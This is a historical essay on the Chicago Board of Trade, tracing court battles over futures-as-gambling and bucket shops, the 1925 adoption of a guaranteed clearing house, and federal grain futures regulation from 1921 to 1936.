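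The Board might have won even if the defence of speculation had failed to convince the Court. According to the syllabus, the summary printed above the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the Board could protect its collection of prices even if it permitted pretended trades, because statistics of crime are property like any other statistics. The Board also kept its rights when it shared the prices in confidence with many people, and its telegraph contracts did not break the antitrust law. Later courts and exchanges nevertheless found the defence of speculation the most useful part of the opinion.

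Justices John Harlan, David Brewer and William Day dissented, but the case summary *Chicago Board of Trade v. Christie Grain* doesn't give their reasons. The Eighth Circuit's opinion is the fullest statement of the view the majority rejected. It relied on the words of the Illinois statute and the Illinois Supreme Court's reading of them. A federal judge could reasonably rule against a market on those grounds even if he thought the market useful. The dissenters may have had the same reasons, but that is a guess.

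### Was there a principle?

Beylin thinks that Holmes reached a sensible result without a principled basis for it. Paying a difference counted as gambling, while buying an opposite contract and then paying the difference counted as trade, even though the same money changed hands. He thinks Holmes looked at the form of the contracts and ignored how they performed. Read charitably, the distinction was about the setting in which people traded, and the exchange's charter was a more specific sign of what Illinois allowed than the state's general gambling law.

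The Louisville shop complicates Holmes's argument. Barr noticed that its customers could perhaps have demanded real grain if they kept up their margins until the delivery date, but he still called the shop a gambling business because nobody did this and "the general course of a man's business" was what counted. If the right to demand delivery is enough to make a contract serious, the shop's contracts might have qualified. Barr's test, however, would also count against the Board, since Warren took delivery of 4 percent.

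The opinion contains most of a principle for distinguishing the exchange from bucket shops. Orders sent to the pit helped set the price, and people who had grain to sell or needed to buy it could fill them. Bets in a bucket shop used that price without affecting it, unless the shop was manipulating the market, and the shop profited directly from its customers' losses. A state might tolerate the exchange and close the bucket shops because of these differences between the institutions, which do not depend on what any trader privately intended. This doesn't mean that a speculator in the pit was doing anything more admirable than one in a bucket shop. Beylin points out that bucket shops could not exist without the exchange's prices, while the exchange could do without the shops, but that is a better reason to call the shops free riders than to call them gamblers.

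### Argument, or a worse rival

For twenty years the comparison with bucket shops did the Board more harm than good. A farmers' newspaper wrote in 1883 that the principle of gambling was the same in both places. Benjamin Hutchinson, who had cornered wheat in 1888, said that year of himself and his fellow speculators, "we're gamblers". Even after the Supreme Court had ruled, C. C. Christie told readers of *Everybody's Magazine* in 1906 that only about 1 percent of the Board's trades ended in delivery and that the Board was "the biggest bucket shop on earth". The journalist Merrill Teague, who had just published a four-part attack on bucket shops, replied that he did not disagree with Christie about the Board.

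The arguments that won in 1905 were not new, since witnesses had explained hedging to Congress in 1892. The outcome depended largely on who was judging. Two appeals courts had reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of trading, and the Supreme Court split six to three.

The shops also helped the Board by allowing it to come to court as the owner of something that other people were taking. Earlier, the exchange's defenders had been brokers trying to collect from losing customers, or witnesses trying to stop Congress from taxing their trade out of existence. A judge who disliked speculation might still object to people using the Board's prices without permission. The shops also gave reformers another target. One reformer claimed in 1887 that bucket shops had lowered farm prices by $2.5 billion since 1880, much as farmers had long blamed the Chicago exchange for low prices. The claim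 is hard to believe, because the shops' bets never reached the exchange.

The Board won in court mainly by argument, since it had not proved that Christie was the worse rival. Its practical victory came from control of its price quotations. Three weeks after *Christie*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the Board to sue in Illinois a Delaware company with its main office in Indiana. In 1907, in *Chamber of Commerce of Minneapolis v. Wells*, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ban on unauthorized use of that exchange's quotations. Hochfelder says that the exchanges spent several years tracking down bucket shops and that the shops soon ceased to exist, although he dates the end of the wider struggle to about 1915.

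Opinion outside the courts changed more slowly. In 1909 a committee appointed by the governor of New York found that a substantial part of trading on the exchange was "virtually gambling". The following year a congressman proposed barring both futures quotations and horse-racing odds from the telegraph wires.

### Carrollton, Missouri

*Christie* protected hedgers and exchange members better than it protected brokers with small-town customers. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on it in *Browne v. Thorn* (1922) to say that hedging was lawful on its face, and also held that a customer could not escape a debt by revealing that he had secretly meant to gamble. But a broker who knew his customer was gambling could still lose in court, as the Uhlmann Grain Company did.

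Uhlmann was a real grain firm, with elevators and seats on several exchanges. In 1924 it opened a branch in Carrollton, a Missouri town of about 3,200 people, and 40 to 50 of them began trading. The five largest customers were two farmers, two clothing merchants and an ice dealer. Some of their orders were as large as 50,000 bushels, and four of them traded 2,360,000 bushels in nine months. The branch manager had assured them that they would never have to receive or deliver any grain. The company sued one of them, A. P. Dickson, for $3,714.06 that it said he owed, and he answered that he had been gambling.

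Unlike a bucket shop, Uhlmann had bought or sold real futures on an exchange to match every order. It had mailed its customers confirmations stating that all transactions contemplated actual delivery. The trial judge nevertheless rewrote the company's own draft of the facts, adding "pretended" and "purported" to nearly every line and turning a statement that none of the trades was fictitious into one that all of them were.

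In *Dickson v. Uhlmann Grain Co.* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment for Dickson. Justice Louis Brandeis distinguished two agreements that Holmes had not needed to separate. The company's contract with another member in Chicago could be valid even though its agreement with Dickson in Missouri was a wager that used the Chicago trade to determine who had won. Brandeis relied on the branch's resemblance to a bucket shop, including its desk, blackboard and telegraph instrument. Missouri's bucket-shop law applied, and the company could not collect. The Illinois Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in 1890, in a case against an agent whose employers may have matched his customers' orders on the Board.

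Justice Pierce Butler dissented, joined by Harlan Stone and Benjamin Cardozo. He pointed out that Uhlmann had carried out every order, earned only its commission, and gained nothing when its customers lost. He seems to have been right on the facts. The company served the same kind of customers as bucket shops, but it did not have the conflict of interest that made bucket shops dangerous.

Some states had already tried to protect brokers in this position. Brandeis listed six that had passed laws between 1917 and 1929 declaring futures contracts valid if traders made them on an exchange and under its rules, though three kept some requirement about delivery. Missouri was not among them. The company argued that federal law protected it anyway, because both the Chicago and Minneapolis exchanges had government approval under the Grain Futures Act of 1922. Brandeis answered that the Act banned trading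 outside approved exchanges but did not make every trade on them valid. Butler agreed, so even the dissenters thought a state could treat a customer's trades on an approved exchange as gambling.

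## How clearing rules changed the market

Uhlmann owed money to other brokers in Chicago whether or not Dickson paid. When Holmes argued in *Christie* that set-off has all the effects of delivery, he assumed that members would pay such debts to one another. The Board of Trade did not guarantee these payments until 1926. Before then, it could expel a member who failed to pay, but the people he owed bore the loss.

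### One default, settled two ways

Suppose Ames, Burke and Cole are members of an exchange, and each trades 100,000 bushels of May wheat. On Monday Ames sells to Burke at 95 cents a bushel. On Tuesday morning Burke sells to Cole at 96 cents. The price then jumps, and Ames gives up and buys from Cole at $1.07. Each of them has now bought and sold the same amount, so nobody has to deliver any wheat. Ames has lost 12 cents a bushel, or $12,000. Burke has made $1,000 and Cole $11,000.

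Without a clearing house, Ames, Burke and Cole can form a ring, since their obligations run in a circle. They cancel the wheat deliveries and settle every contract at the latest price, $1.07, so Ames owes Burke $12,000 and Burke owes Cole $11,000. Cole and Ames traded at $1.07, so they owe each other nothing.

Ames had $8,000 on Monday, but nobody asked him for a deposit, and he has since lost it trading oats, so he pays Burke nothing. Burke owes Cole $11,000 and has only $8,000. He hands over all of it and goes bankrupt on a trade that should have earned him $1,000. Cole is left $3,000 short. He had no reason to ask about Ames's finances, because Ames didn't owe him anything.

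If a clearing house stands between the traders, it accepts Monday's trade and replaces the contract between Ames and Burke with two new ones. Ames has sold to the clearing house at 95 cents, and Burke has bought from it at the same price. On Monday evening Ames and Burke each deposit a margin of 8 cents a bushel, or $8,000. On Tuesday evening Ames owes $12,000 and can't pay. The clearing house keeps his deposit, takes the other $4,000 from its own capital, and pays Burke and Cole in full.

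| | If everyone pays | Ring, Ames defaults | Clearing house, Ames defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | −$12,000 | $0 | −$8,000 |
| Burke | +$1,000 | −$8,000 | +$1,000 |
| Cole | +$11,000 | +$8,000 | +$11,000 |
| Clearing house | none | none | −$4,000 |

The $4,000 is still a loss, and the clearing house's members bear it because they own its capital, so they all have a reason to insist on adequate deposits from Ames.

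A clearing house also reduces what each firm has to know about the others. In the ring, Burke has to know whether Ames can pay. Cole has to know whether Burke can pay, which depends on Ames and every other firm that owes Burke money. Neither can see anyone else's books. With a clearing house, each of the three has to know only that the clearing house is sound. The clearing house has to know whether all three can pay, and it is well placed to find out because their trades pass through it.

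The economist Moser (1994) argues in *Origins of the Modern Exchange Clearinghouse* that the ring system was open to chains of failure because members had to judge each other's credit without knowing each other's exposures. But rings were better than leaving every contract open until May. They removed some of the links in a chain of debts and released margin, since a trader who had bought from one member and sold to another might otherwise have to keep deposits on both contracts. Members could choose whether to join a ring, but the result was binding once they did. In 1879 an Illinois court held that it bound even a customer who did not know of the custom and whose broker had accepted a substitute trader who later failed.

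Defaults of this kind happened in Chicago. When George Phillips went bankrupt in 1902, according to Moser, 748 members lost money, more than 42 percent of the membership. In July 1923 the firm of Jackson Brothers told the Board that it had defaulted to two firms on 15,000 bushels of oats because two others had defaulted to it. The rules let members demand margin from each other, payable within an hour, but a grain company complained in 1920 that very few members paid before the close, even when the call came at nine in the morning.

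### Two dates for the same institution

The CFTC's official timeline dates the first clearing organization for CBOT contracts to 1883, "initially on a voluntary basis". Beylin gives the same date but notes that others, including a former CFTC chairman, trace the first real guarantee to about 1925. Kroszner (2006), in *Central Counterparty Clearing*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, favors the later date, but the two dates refer to different services.

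The clearing house that opened on 24 September 1883 handled payments. Each day, a member who owed more than he was owed paid it the difference, and a member who was owed more collected the difference. Moser cites a newspaper report that it processed 26,986 cheques in its first fourteen weeks, when the old method would have needed 260,000. From 1884 it also recorded trades when members made them. But if a member failed, the clearing house owed nothing to his creditors. In the example, it would have saved Ames, Burke and Cole some paperwork, but Burke would still have gone bankrupt.

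The corporation that opened on 4 January 1926 guaranteed the trades it accepted, as the clearing house in the example does. Members bought shares in it at $2,500 each and could clear trades in proportion to their holdings. By early November 1925 they had taken 680 shares, for a total of $1.7 million. The corporation marked every open contract to the market price each day, so that losers paid before their losses could build up. Kroszner explains that if a member defaulted, the clearing house used his margin first and then its own capital, and if the capital ran out, it could require the other members to buy more shares.

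The guarantee had limits. If a member's cheque failed the next morning, the clearing house could reject his trades from the day before. It would therefore have rejected Ames's Tuesday purchase. It would then have had to buy wheat in his place at Wednesday's price, and Cole would have had to find another buyer. The Board's lawyer also advised that two members could still agree to settle with each other outside the clearing house.

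### Why Chicago was late

Chicago was the largest futures market in the country and among the last of the major grain exchanges to adopt a central guarantee. European coffee exchanges had them in the nineteenth century. Minneapolis adopted the first American one in 1891, Kansas City copied it in 1899, and Duluth did so in 1909. Some Chicago members proposed a guarantee in 1903, and a committee worked out a plan by 1907, but Moser found no record of a vote on it. The First World War interrupted another plan in 1917.

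On 27 October 1919 more than 100 members, two of them future presidents of the exchange, signed a petition for central clearing. They wrote that every other important exchange in the world used it. The directors rejected the petition in January 1920, on the grounds that no change was necessary, and the members voted the idea down that October. Moser gives the results of five ballots on changes to the clearing system:

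| Ballot | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| September 1911 | 75 | 656 |
| January 1915 | 272 | 528 |
| October 1920 | 228 | 502 |
| January 1922 | 418 | 423 |
| September 1925 | 601 | 281 |

The 1911 plan would have pooled margin without guaranteeing contracts, so that vote is not quite comparable with the later ones.

The exchange's customers had good reasons to want clearing. Joseph Griffin, one of the petitioners, became president of the exchange and complained in its 1921 annual report that Chicago was losing hedging business to markets with a modern clearing house. Hedgers needed less capital in those markets, he wrote. A miller whose futures had risen in value could not easily draw on the gain while his contract depended on another firm's credit.

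Some of the largest firms had reasons to oppose a clearing house. Traders who had to worry about being paid preferred to deal with rich, well-known houses, and a clearing house would make a small firm's contract as good as a large one's. Kroszner cites an account by the economist Craig Pirrong that financially strong members delayed clearing in American futures markets because they would lose this advantage and implicitly subsidize weaker firms. Frank Carey, the exchange's president in 1925, thought the resistance came from members who were lenient about margin calls.

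Members also disliked showing their positions to anyone, and a clearing house would see all of them. During the 1922 campaign, a member named John Hill Jr. warned that pit traders who used a clearing house might be breaking the Illinois bucket-shop law. Like a bucket shop, a clearing house takes the other side of a customer's trade and has no use for wheat. The comparison was poor, because a clearing house buys exactly as much as it sells and gains nothing when a customer loses. The exchange's leaders obtained a lawyer's opinion that the plan was legal, but they lost the vote by five.

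The proposal remained in dispute. Fred Lewis, the exchange's first vice-president, wrote in October 1924 that central clearing was "all impracticable in a gigantic market like Chicago", and he accused a colleague of abusing an official position by campaigning for it. But that autumn the members approved a new cotton contract with its own clearing house, which opened in January 1925. Members may have found clearing easier to accept in a market where no firm yet had a position to protect.

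### The arrangement with Secretary Jardine

The wheat price swung violently in early 1925, when the speculator Arthur Cutten was the most prominent trader, which gave the exchange's leaders another chance to set up a clearing house. Millers had the most to lose if a trader on the other side of a hedge failed in such a market, and in May their national federation demanded a clearing house like the one in Minneapolis. William Jardine, the Secretary of Agriculture, was already pressing the exchange to reform. On 17 June L. F. Gates, a former president of the exchange who handled much of its business in Washington, told Carey it might be a good time to get the clearing house through.

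Carey put Griffin in charge of a committee two days later. He then asked members in five other cities to sign a petition and asked their exchanges to commend the Chicago plan. Kansas City did both. Carey did not think this would be enough, and he began to consider asking Jardine to press the exchange's own members.

Saleuddin's *Lessons from Another Crisis* (2015) uses the exchange's private correspondence to date what followed. On 10 July, Carey wanted Jardine to "order" the Board to set up a clearing house for its own good. On 20 July, Carey told Gates he was quite sure Jardine would be willing to write a letter advising it. Gates had already wired a colleague in Washington to find out whether he would. Opponents were telling members that Jardine had never recommended a clearing house, and a letter from him would have silenced them.

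Jardine's first public statement was of little use to Carey. On 23 July a Chicago newspaper reported that Jardine would bring in the government if the Board had not cleaned itself up by 1 January. He complained of gambling and said that "little men and scalpers" controlled the exchange, but he did not order a clearing house. The directors were furious and instructed Carey to take the matter up with Jardine, so Carey had to protest against the government's pressure while privately asking for more of it.

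On 30 July Carey wrote to Jardine again, saying that his opponents were telling people on the trading floor that the clearing house was his personal project. He asked "how strong a letter would you care to write us", and suggested a public statement from Washington would work better than a private one. Saleuddin names Armour Grain, one of the largest firms in the trade, among the powerful opponents in these years.

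Early in August the directors voted ten to four against putting a petition from 464 members to a ballot. The reason they gave that summer, which Moser quotes, was that the members had defeated the idea every time. Carey assured the head of the millers' federation that the directors would have to hold a vote if the petitioners applied again. Meanwhile Carey heard through two lawyers that Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, agreed with Jardine and expected Congress to act if the exchange did not.

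On 15 August, Saleuddin reports, Jardine officially threatened the Board with legislation if it did not adopt a clearing house. Gates and a colleague wrote from Washington that the relevant committees of Congress supported Jardine, and their letter circulated among the members. On 3 September the members voted for the clearing house, 601 to 281.

The threat was weaker than it looked, because Arthur Capper, the Kansas senator who had sponsored the Grain Futures Act, saw no chance of amending it that year. Most members had no way of knowing this, or that their president had helped to arrange the threat. After the vote, Carey told readers of the *Country Gentleman* that the exchange had made its reforms "of its own initiative".

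### Who brought clearing to Chicago

Kroszner's speech, which relies on Moser's archival work, presents the history of clearing in Chicago as an example of how market forces can produce effective private regulation. Moser himself concludes that regulators did not impose the guarantee, and that members accepted it once two objections had been removed. The first was that a clearing house's contracts were wagers because it never meant to take delivery, a claim *Christie* had rejected. The second, about privacy, no longer mattered after 1923, when the Grain Futures Administration (GFA), the office in the Department of Agriculture that supervised grain futures, required regular reports of positions. Members then had to report their trades either directly to the government or to a clearing house that the exchange controlled, which would give the government only totals, except for the largest traders.

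The part of this explanation about gambling law is less convincing than the part about privacy. Minneapolis and Kansas City had central clearing before *Christie*, although under other states' laws. Chicago members rejected even a limited reform by almost nine to one in 1911, six years after *Christie* had supposedly removed the legal obstacle. The part about privacy implies that the government deserves some of the credit, because a federal rule had created the choice.

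Saleuddin thinks that Secretary Jardine and the GFA cajoled the members into accepting a clearing house. Moser worked largely from the directors' minutes, which would not record a president's private request for a threat, and the letters show that this was not simply self-regulation. But the letters do not prove that the members would have voted no without Jardine. Support had already risen from 31 percent in 1920 to just under half in 1922, and customers were pressing harder after the price swings of 1925. Jardine's threat probably enlarged the majority, and the proposal might have failed without it.

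Economists call the exchange's difficulty a collective action problem, in which a group would gain from a change but enough of its members have reason to block it or avoid doing their part. The exchange's leaders solved it by using the government's limited authority. This worked only because they already wanted the reform. If Carey had shared Lewis's opinion, Jardine would have had to threaten the whole exchange with a law that Congress was unlikely to pass.

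### Clearing and the charge of gambling

Central clearing made futures contracts safer, but the order of events suggests that it was not what made them respectable. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Christie* in May 1905, more than twenty years before central clearing began in Chicago. Holmes compared the settlement of differences to the work of a clearing house, but the Board's only clearing house in 1905 was the payments office of 1883. He accepted set-off among members who still bore the risk of each other's default. By Moser's account, the legal victory helped make central clearing possible.

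The charge of gambling also survived the decision. In 1925 Time quoted Jardine, who was sympathetic to the Board, as saying that when the price moved 15 cents in a day "there is undoubtedly gambling going on". He was complaining about speculation and price swings, but a clearing house guarantees a speculator's contract just as it guarantees a miller's, so it would have paid Cole his $11,000 whether he was a grain merchant or a speculator.

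In June 1925, while the exchange was preparing its campaign, Brand, a GFA official, wrote to Capper that "No clearing house can prevent manipulation, nor even curb it." He thought Minneapolis and Kansas City had perfect clearing houses, which helped the brokerage firms there but neither protected the public nor purified speculation. He hoped the "shifty" Board of Trade men would not fool Jardine. Brand underestimated the benefit to the public, since a miller with a hedge also gained from the guarantee. But he was right that a clearing house could not stop a rich trader from cornering wheat. The exchange addressed that problem separately by creating a committee to police its members' conduct.

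Clearing also left the legal relationship between customers and their brokers unchanged. Brandeis's 1933 ruling for Dickson concerned the agreement between a customer and his broker in Missouri. A clearing house in Chicago changed what brokers owed one another, but a court could still find that a customer and his broker were gambling.

Clearing answered a challenge to performance rather than to values. It made the exchange's strongest argument, that futures let people hedge, truer in practice. A hedge is useful only if the other side pays, and the other side is most likely to fail when prices have moved a long way, which is when the hedger most needs the money. A clearing house also let merchants trade with whoever offered the best price instead of favoring the firms with the best credit. An observer in Kansas City had written by 1911 that the new system removed an evil that concentrated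 futures trading in the stronger firms.

Clearing also produced records. When the Federal Trade Commission studied the grain trade around 1920, it struggled to establish how much trading took place on the exchanges. Minneapolis was the exception, which the Commission attributed to the clearing system there. A clearing house has to know each member's position to set margins, and a government that wanted to watch the largest traders needed much of the same information.

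## How federal regulation protected futures trading, and who shaped it

The Grain Futures Administration got its power to demand records of members' positions from a law that the exchanges had helped shape. Congress first regulated grain futures in August 1921, after the price of wheat had fallen by more than half since 1920. The sponsors of the 1921 law were Senator Arthur Capper and Representative Tincher, both of Kansas. Capper had called the Chicago Board of Trade "the biggest gambling hell in the world", but their law left the Board in business and taxed its competitors.

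### A tax on everyone else

The Future Trading Act of 1921 taxed grain futures contracts at 20 cents a bushel. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hill v. Wallace* (1922), wheat was selling for $1.05 a bushel when members of the Board challenged the tax, so nobody could afford to pay it. Representative Butterworth had proposed the same rate in 1890 for futures dealers in general, but the 1921 Act exempted trades on any exchange that the Secretary of Agriculture had approved as a "contract market".

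To win approval, an exchange had to be in a city where a substantial amount of physical grain was sold. It had to keep records of every trade for three years and open them to government inspectors. It also had to stop its members from spreading false reports and manipulating prices, and admit representatives of farmers' cooperatives. Bucket shops could meet none of these conditions. At the House hearings, someone said approvingly that the bill would wipe them out.

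### What the exchange said and what it wrote

The Board's members protested loudly against the law, but its leaders were much calmer in their letters, which Saleuddin (2017) compared with the public record in *The United States Federal Government and the Making of Modern Futures Markets*. The president, Joseph Griffin, wrote in June 1921 that the Board's amendments "would pretty largely draw the teeth from the Bill". L. F. Gates, lobbying in Washington, thought it better to accept an amended bill than to invite "other and possibly more vicious legislation" in the next session. Illinois legislators had been considering measures against futures that spring, and a mild federal law might discourage others. A letter between Griffin and the Board's secretary on 16 August, days before the bill became law, includes the statement that "the bill is drafted substantially as we wished".

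Griffin told senators at the hearings that he endorsed Tincher's bill, so the hearings were not simply a pretence of opposition. Public and private conduct differed more sharply in a fight over "private wires", the telegraph lines that connected brokers' country offices to Chicago. Uhlmann later opened one of these offices in Carrollton. Tincher believed that 95 percent of "pure gambling" took place in them, and an early version of the bill would have closed them. More than 200 members of the Board also petitioned to restrict the wires. Gates told the senators that a handful of men with competitive motives were behind the petition, and he produced a rival one with almost twice as many signatures.

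The Senate committee dropped the clause. Capper then put back a version so weak that Gates privately called it "as innocent and harmless as a new-born babe". Gates proposed to keep protesting in general terms without drawing attention to the wording, so that the senators would either remove the clause or pass it in its harmless form. The final Act left it out.

The Board's leaders cared more about the cooperatives. A farmers' cooperative would charge its members the exchange's fixed commission and then return most of it as a dividend, in effect undercutting every other broker. The Board could not persuade Congress to remove the clause admitting cooperatives, but it won a right of appeal that let an exchange keep a cooperative out while the case went on. The Farmers National Grain Corporation, a large cooperative, applied to join the clearing house and was refused early in 1932. It got in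 two years later, after spending several hundred thousand dollars.

Capper also wrote differently in private. In 1931 he told a GFA official that he was amazed how many people wanted to abolish futures trading, and thought they might change their minds if they understood the problem better. His constituents included Kansas millers, who needed futures to hedge and suffered when speculators cornered the market.

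### Hill v. Wallace

Eight members of the Board opposed the law and sued. They named their own exchange as a defendant, alongside Henry C. Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, because the directors had refused to bring the case. The eight said the directors were afraid of antagonizing the officials who would enforce the Act. They themselves feared that the cooperatives would destroy the value of their memberships, then worth more than $7,000 each. The Board asked the trial court to dismiss the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's order in *Hill v. Wallace* (1921) barred the Board from seeking approval in the meantime and required the eight to post a $25,000 bond in case the Act proved valid.

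It did not. On 15 May 1922, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress was using the tax as a penalty to force exchanges to obey regulations, and that the power to tax did not stretch so far. Chester Morrill, the Agriculture Department official who drafted the bill, had warned Capper of this risk. (A separate tax on options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell without an obligation, survived until the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trusler v. Crooks* (1926) struck it down for the same reason.)

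The government also defended the Act under Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The justices answered that a sale of futures between two members in Chicago was a local transaction. But they added that Congress could regulate such sales if it concluded, from evidence, that they directly obstructed or burdened interstate trade, which showed Morrill what a valid law would have to contain.

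The Board's leaders were annoyed with the eight. Gates later complained that a few impatient members had destroyed a tolerable law at a bad moment. The moment was bad because traders had been squeezing the May wheat contract in Chicago. High prices had drawn wheat to the city from all over the country, it had piled up almost unsaleable, and the price had crashed. Even the Board's directors were embarrassed. An early draft of the replacement law would have let the Secretary deal with conditions that made such squeezes easier, including a shortage of approved warehouse space, but that power was dropped before the bill passed, which Saleuddin thinks was probably due to lobbying.

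### The Grain Futures Act

The Grain Futures Act of September 1922 kept most of the old law's conditions and replaced the tax with a prohibition. Nobody could use the mail, the telegraph or any other interstate communication to offer or accept grain futures except through a member of a contract market. Congress exempted people who owned the grain they were selling or the land on which it would grow.

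Congress supplied the missing findings in Section 3, which the U.S. Supreme Court reproduced in *Board of Trade v. Olsen* (1923). It found that futures trading was "affected with a national public interest", that dealers and millers used it to hedge, and that people throughout the country used its prices. It also found that these prices were open to manipulation, which caused sudden swings that burdened interstate trade. Congress thus used both the exchanges' best defence and the farmers' main complaint to justify regulation. The section did not describe futures trading as gambling.

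The Board sued this time. Saleuddin reads the suit as an effort to settle the law's authority, since the Board's president told Wallace that members would obey more readily if the courts upheld the law. The next president, John Stream, warned members that winning might bring something worse. But the Board's lawyer thought the Act unconstitutional, and his bill came to $31,285, which is a lot to spend challenging a law the Board hoped to keep. The leaders probably thought they could accept either result.

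They lost in April 1923, with two justices dissenting. The Board had argued that futures trading was too remote from the movement of real grain for Congress to regulate it. It had also filed affidavits from many economists to show that futures trading steadied grain prices. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, pointed out that these claims were hard to reconcile. If futures trading steadies the cash price, it influences that price, so someone who manipulates futures can disrupt the trade in real wheat. His main example was the squeeze of May 1922.

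Taft held that Congress had enough evidence for its finding on how common manipulation was, and that the courts had to accept that finding. He also held that the Board's business affected the public, so Congress could make it admit cooperatives even if its memberships lost value. Holmes had treated the national importance of Chicago prices as a reason to protect the exchange in 1905, while Taft treated it as a reason to supervise the exchange.

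The justices declined to rule on three provisions because none had yet harmed the plaintiffs. The first banned using the mail and the telegraph for futures business outside contract markets. The second punished people who sent out false crop or market reports. The third let a commission of the Secretaries of Agriculture and Commerce and the Attorney General bar an individual trader from every contract market.

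### What approval was worth

An exchange approved as a contract market took on duties, and if it neglected them the commission could suspend it for up to six months or revoke its approval. Saleuddin thinks this punishment was too drastic to be a credible threat, because closing the Chicago market would have hurt the millers and dealers whom the Act was meant to help.

In return, approved exchanges received legal protection from unapproved competitors. Saleuddin calls the result a monopoly, though the exchanges in Kansas City and Minneapolis could win approval too. Chicago handled 80 to 85 percent of American futures trading in both 1910 and 1940, so the Act may have helped preserve its position but did not noticeably improve it. Most bucket shops had already closed by about 1915, if Hochfelder's dates are right, so the ban would have helped the exchanges far more in 1890. It also did nothing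 about members of approved exchanges who "bucketed" their customers' orders as those shops had done.

Protection from state law was probably worth more. The Kansas Supreme Court held that the 1922 Act had displaced (in legal terms, preempted) the criminal provisions of the state's law against futures trading, even for trades made entirely within Kansas on approved exchanges. A Missouri court reached a similar result for customers who traded in Chicago across state lines. Saleuddin concludes that the states lost their power over the exchanges and that the Act also protected brokers from customers who pleaded that their trades were gambling.

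The second half of this conclusion goes too far. The Carrollton case showed in 1933 that a small-town customer could still escape his debts to a broker, even though a state could no longer close the market.

The Act's effect on the exchange's reputation is harder to measure. The Board's secretary, John Mauff, told the GFA in June 1923 that a statute had upheld the legality of the futures contract for perhaps the first time anywhere. A few weeks earlier J. W. T. Duvel, the agency's supervisor in Chicago, had proposed printing on each contract that it was "subject to supervision by the Secretary of Agriculture". The line would have assured customers in country offices that the government was watching, though the government was much better able to watch than to intervene.

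### Finding out who traded

Before 1923 nobody knew how much grain futures trading took place in Chicago. At a House hearing in January 1921, Tincher asked Gates whether the government would have to go through each firm's books to find out. Gates said yes, and swore that neither the exchange nor anyone in it had the totals. Senate witnesses later used commission income to estimate that trading came to almost 20 billion bushels a year, with less than 1 percent delivered.

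The exchanges had reasons to leave the matter vague. Critics had been comparing trading volume with the size of the harvest since the 1880s. Members also feared that rivals would profit from knowing their positions. When a Kansas City member gave a newspaper some figures on open contracts in 1921, his exchange condemned the disclosure and banned similar disclosures.

Wallace told Congress that nobody seemed to know what ought to be done about the exchanges, and he wanted authority to investigate everything that happened on them. In 1921 the Board's leaders had considered this part of the law harmless, but they learned otherwise in 1923. That year Morrill wrote rules requiring members to report to the GFA every account that traded or held at least 500,000 bushels, or $500,000 worth of wheat at $1 a bushel. By the end of the decade the GFA was publishing daily figures for volume and open contracts.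 Economists made good use of these figures, as the next section describes.

Under this arrangement, the GFA could see large positions but could not punish anyone for manipulating the price. The power to discipline members belonged to the exchange, which could not see the GFA's data. An official who found something suspicious could give the evidence to the exchange but could not make it act.

### The Cutten market

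The system soon faced its first serious test. Wheat rose through 1924 and reached $2.06 a bushel in January 1925. The best-known buyer was Arthur Cutten, a Chicago speculator. Saleuddin puts the fall from that peak at 27 percent, which would bring the price down to about $1.50. People called the episode the "Cutten corner", although nobody proved that he had cornered the market.

The GFA went through the records of the large accounts, and its report, *Fluctuations in Wheat Futures*, reached the Senate in June 1926. The investigators blamed the price swings mainly on heavy trading by a few big speculators. Nobody outside the brokerage firms could have made such a study five years earlier. But it could not settle the question of cause, because account records show who bought on a day when wheat went up, not whether someone who bought a million bushels that day pushed up the price or was following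 it.

Capper wondered whether an amendment to the Act would have prevented the trouble. Charles Brand of the GFA advised him to exhaust the existing law first, and neither the Agriculture Department nor Congress was ready to write a new one. Secretary Jardine therefore had to rely on threats instead of legislation in the summer of 1925. Besides the clearing house, his threats led to a Business Conduct Committee, which the exchange set up in 1926 to investigate and restrain its own members. The GFA could now take its evidence to the committee, but the committee answered to the exchange, and how hard it pressed a rich member depended on the other members.

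### From gambler to customer

The GFA kept asking for more power. In 1929 Duvel noticed that senators were reluctant to attach his amendments to a farm bill because doing so would "bring down on them the entire forces of the Grain Exchanges". For a time the department even suspended the reports on large accounts. In May 1933, after wheat had fallen as low as 43 cents, the Secretary had to explain the suspension to the Senate.

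Cutten's case showed how little the Act could do. Henry A. Wallace, Secretary of Agriculture from 1933 and son of the Secretary in *Hill v. Wallace*, accused him of having hidden the size of his positions from the GFA in 1930 and 1931. The commission ordered every contract market to refuse his trades for two years, relying on the Act's paragraph about excluding traders. The justices had not ruled on that paragraph in 1923, and it applied to a person who "is violating" the Act. Cutten answered that he might have violated the Act in the past but was not doing so now.

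The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him in *Wallace v. Cutten*, decided on 18 May 1936. Some histories date the case to 1935, when a federal appeals court ruled the same way. Justice Brandeis wrote that the law covered only present violations and that the court could not extend it to past ones. A concealed position usually comes to light after the trader has closed it, so the ruling left the government with almost no means of punishing concealment.

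Congress was already working on a stronger law, and the Commodity Exchange Act followed four weeks later, on 15 June 1936. A Minnesota congressman had called an earlier version Russian, lacking only "the cellars of Petrograd and mines of Siberia". The act covered past violations as well as present ones, made manipulation a crime, allowed the commission to limit the size of speculators' positions, and banned options on the regulated commodities. It also extended federal supervision beyond grain to cotton, butter, eggs and several other goods.

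The Act required brokers who took orders from ordinary customers to register with the government and to keep customers' margin separate from the firm's own money. If the Chicago dentist's broker went bankrupt, the dentist's $400 would no longer be mixed with the money available to the firm's general creditors. The Act also made it an offence for an exchange member to cheat a customer or bucket an order, so the ban on bucketing now applied on the exchange's own floor.

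Saleuddin argues that the 1936 Act grew out of government research that portrayed small speculators as needing protection from the industry. In 1921 Tincher and Capper had wanted to protect them by closing the country offices that took their orders. In 1933 A. P. Dickson had escaped his debt by arguing in court that he had been gambling. The Act left small speculators free to speculate and regulated their brokers instead. Nobody had to decide whether they were gamblers, because their money deserved the same protection either way.

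### Who was in charge

Scholars disagree about whether the exchange, the farmers or the government was responsible for federal regulation. In the traditional account, angry farmers attacked a free market. John Stassen, a former lawyer for the Board, described futures legislation as largely the story of one institution fending off politicians who wanted to shut it down. The letters from 1921 make this hard to believe for the first two Acts, since the Board's leaders helped write the amendments and wanted the amended legislation to pass.

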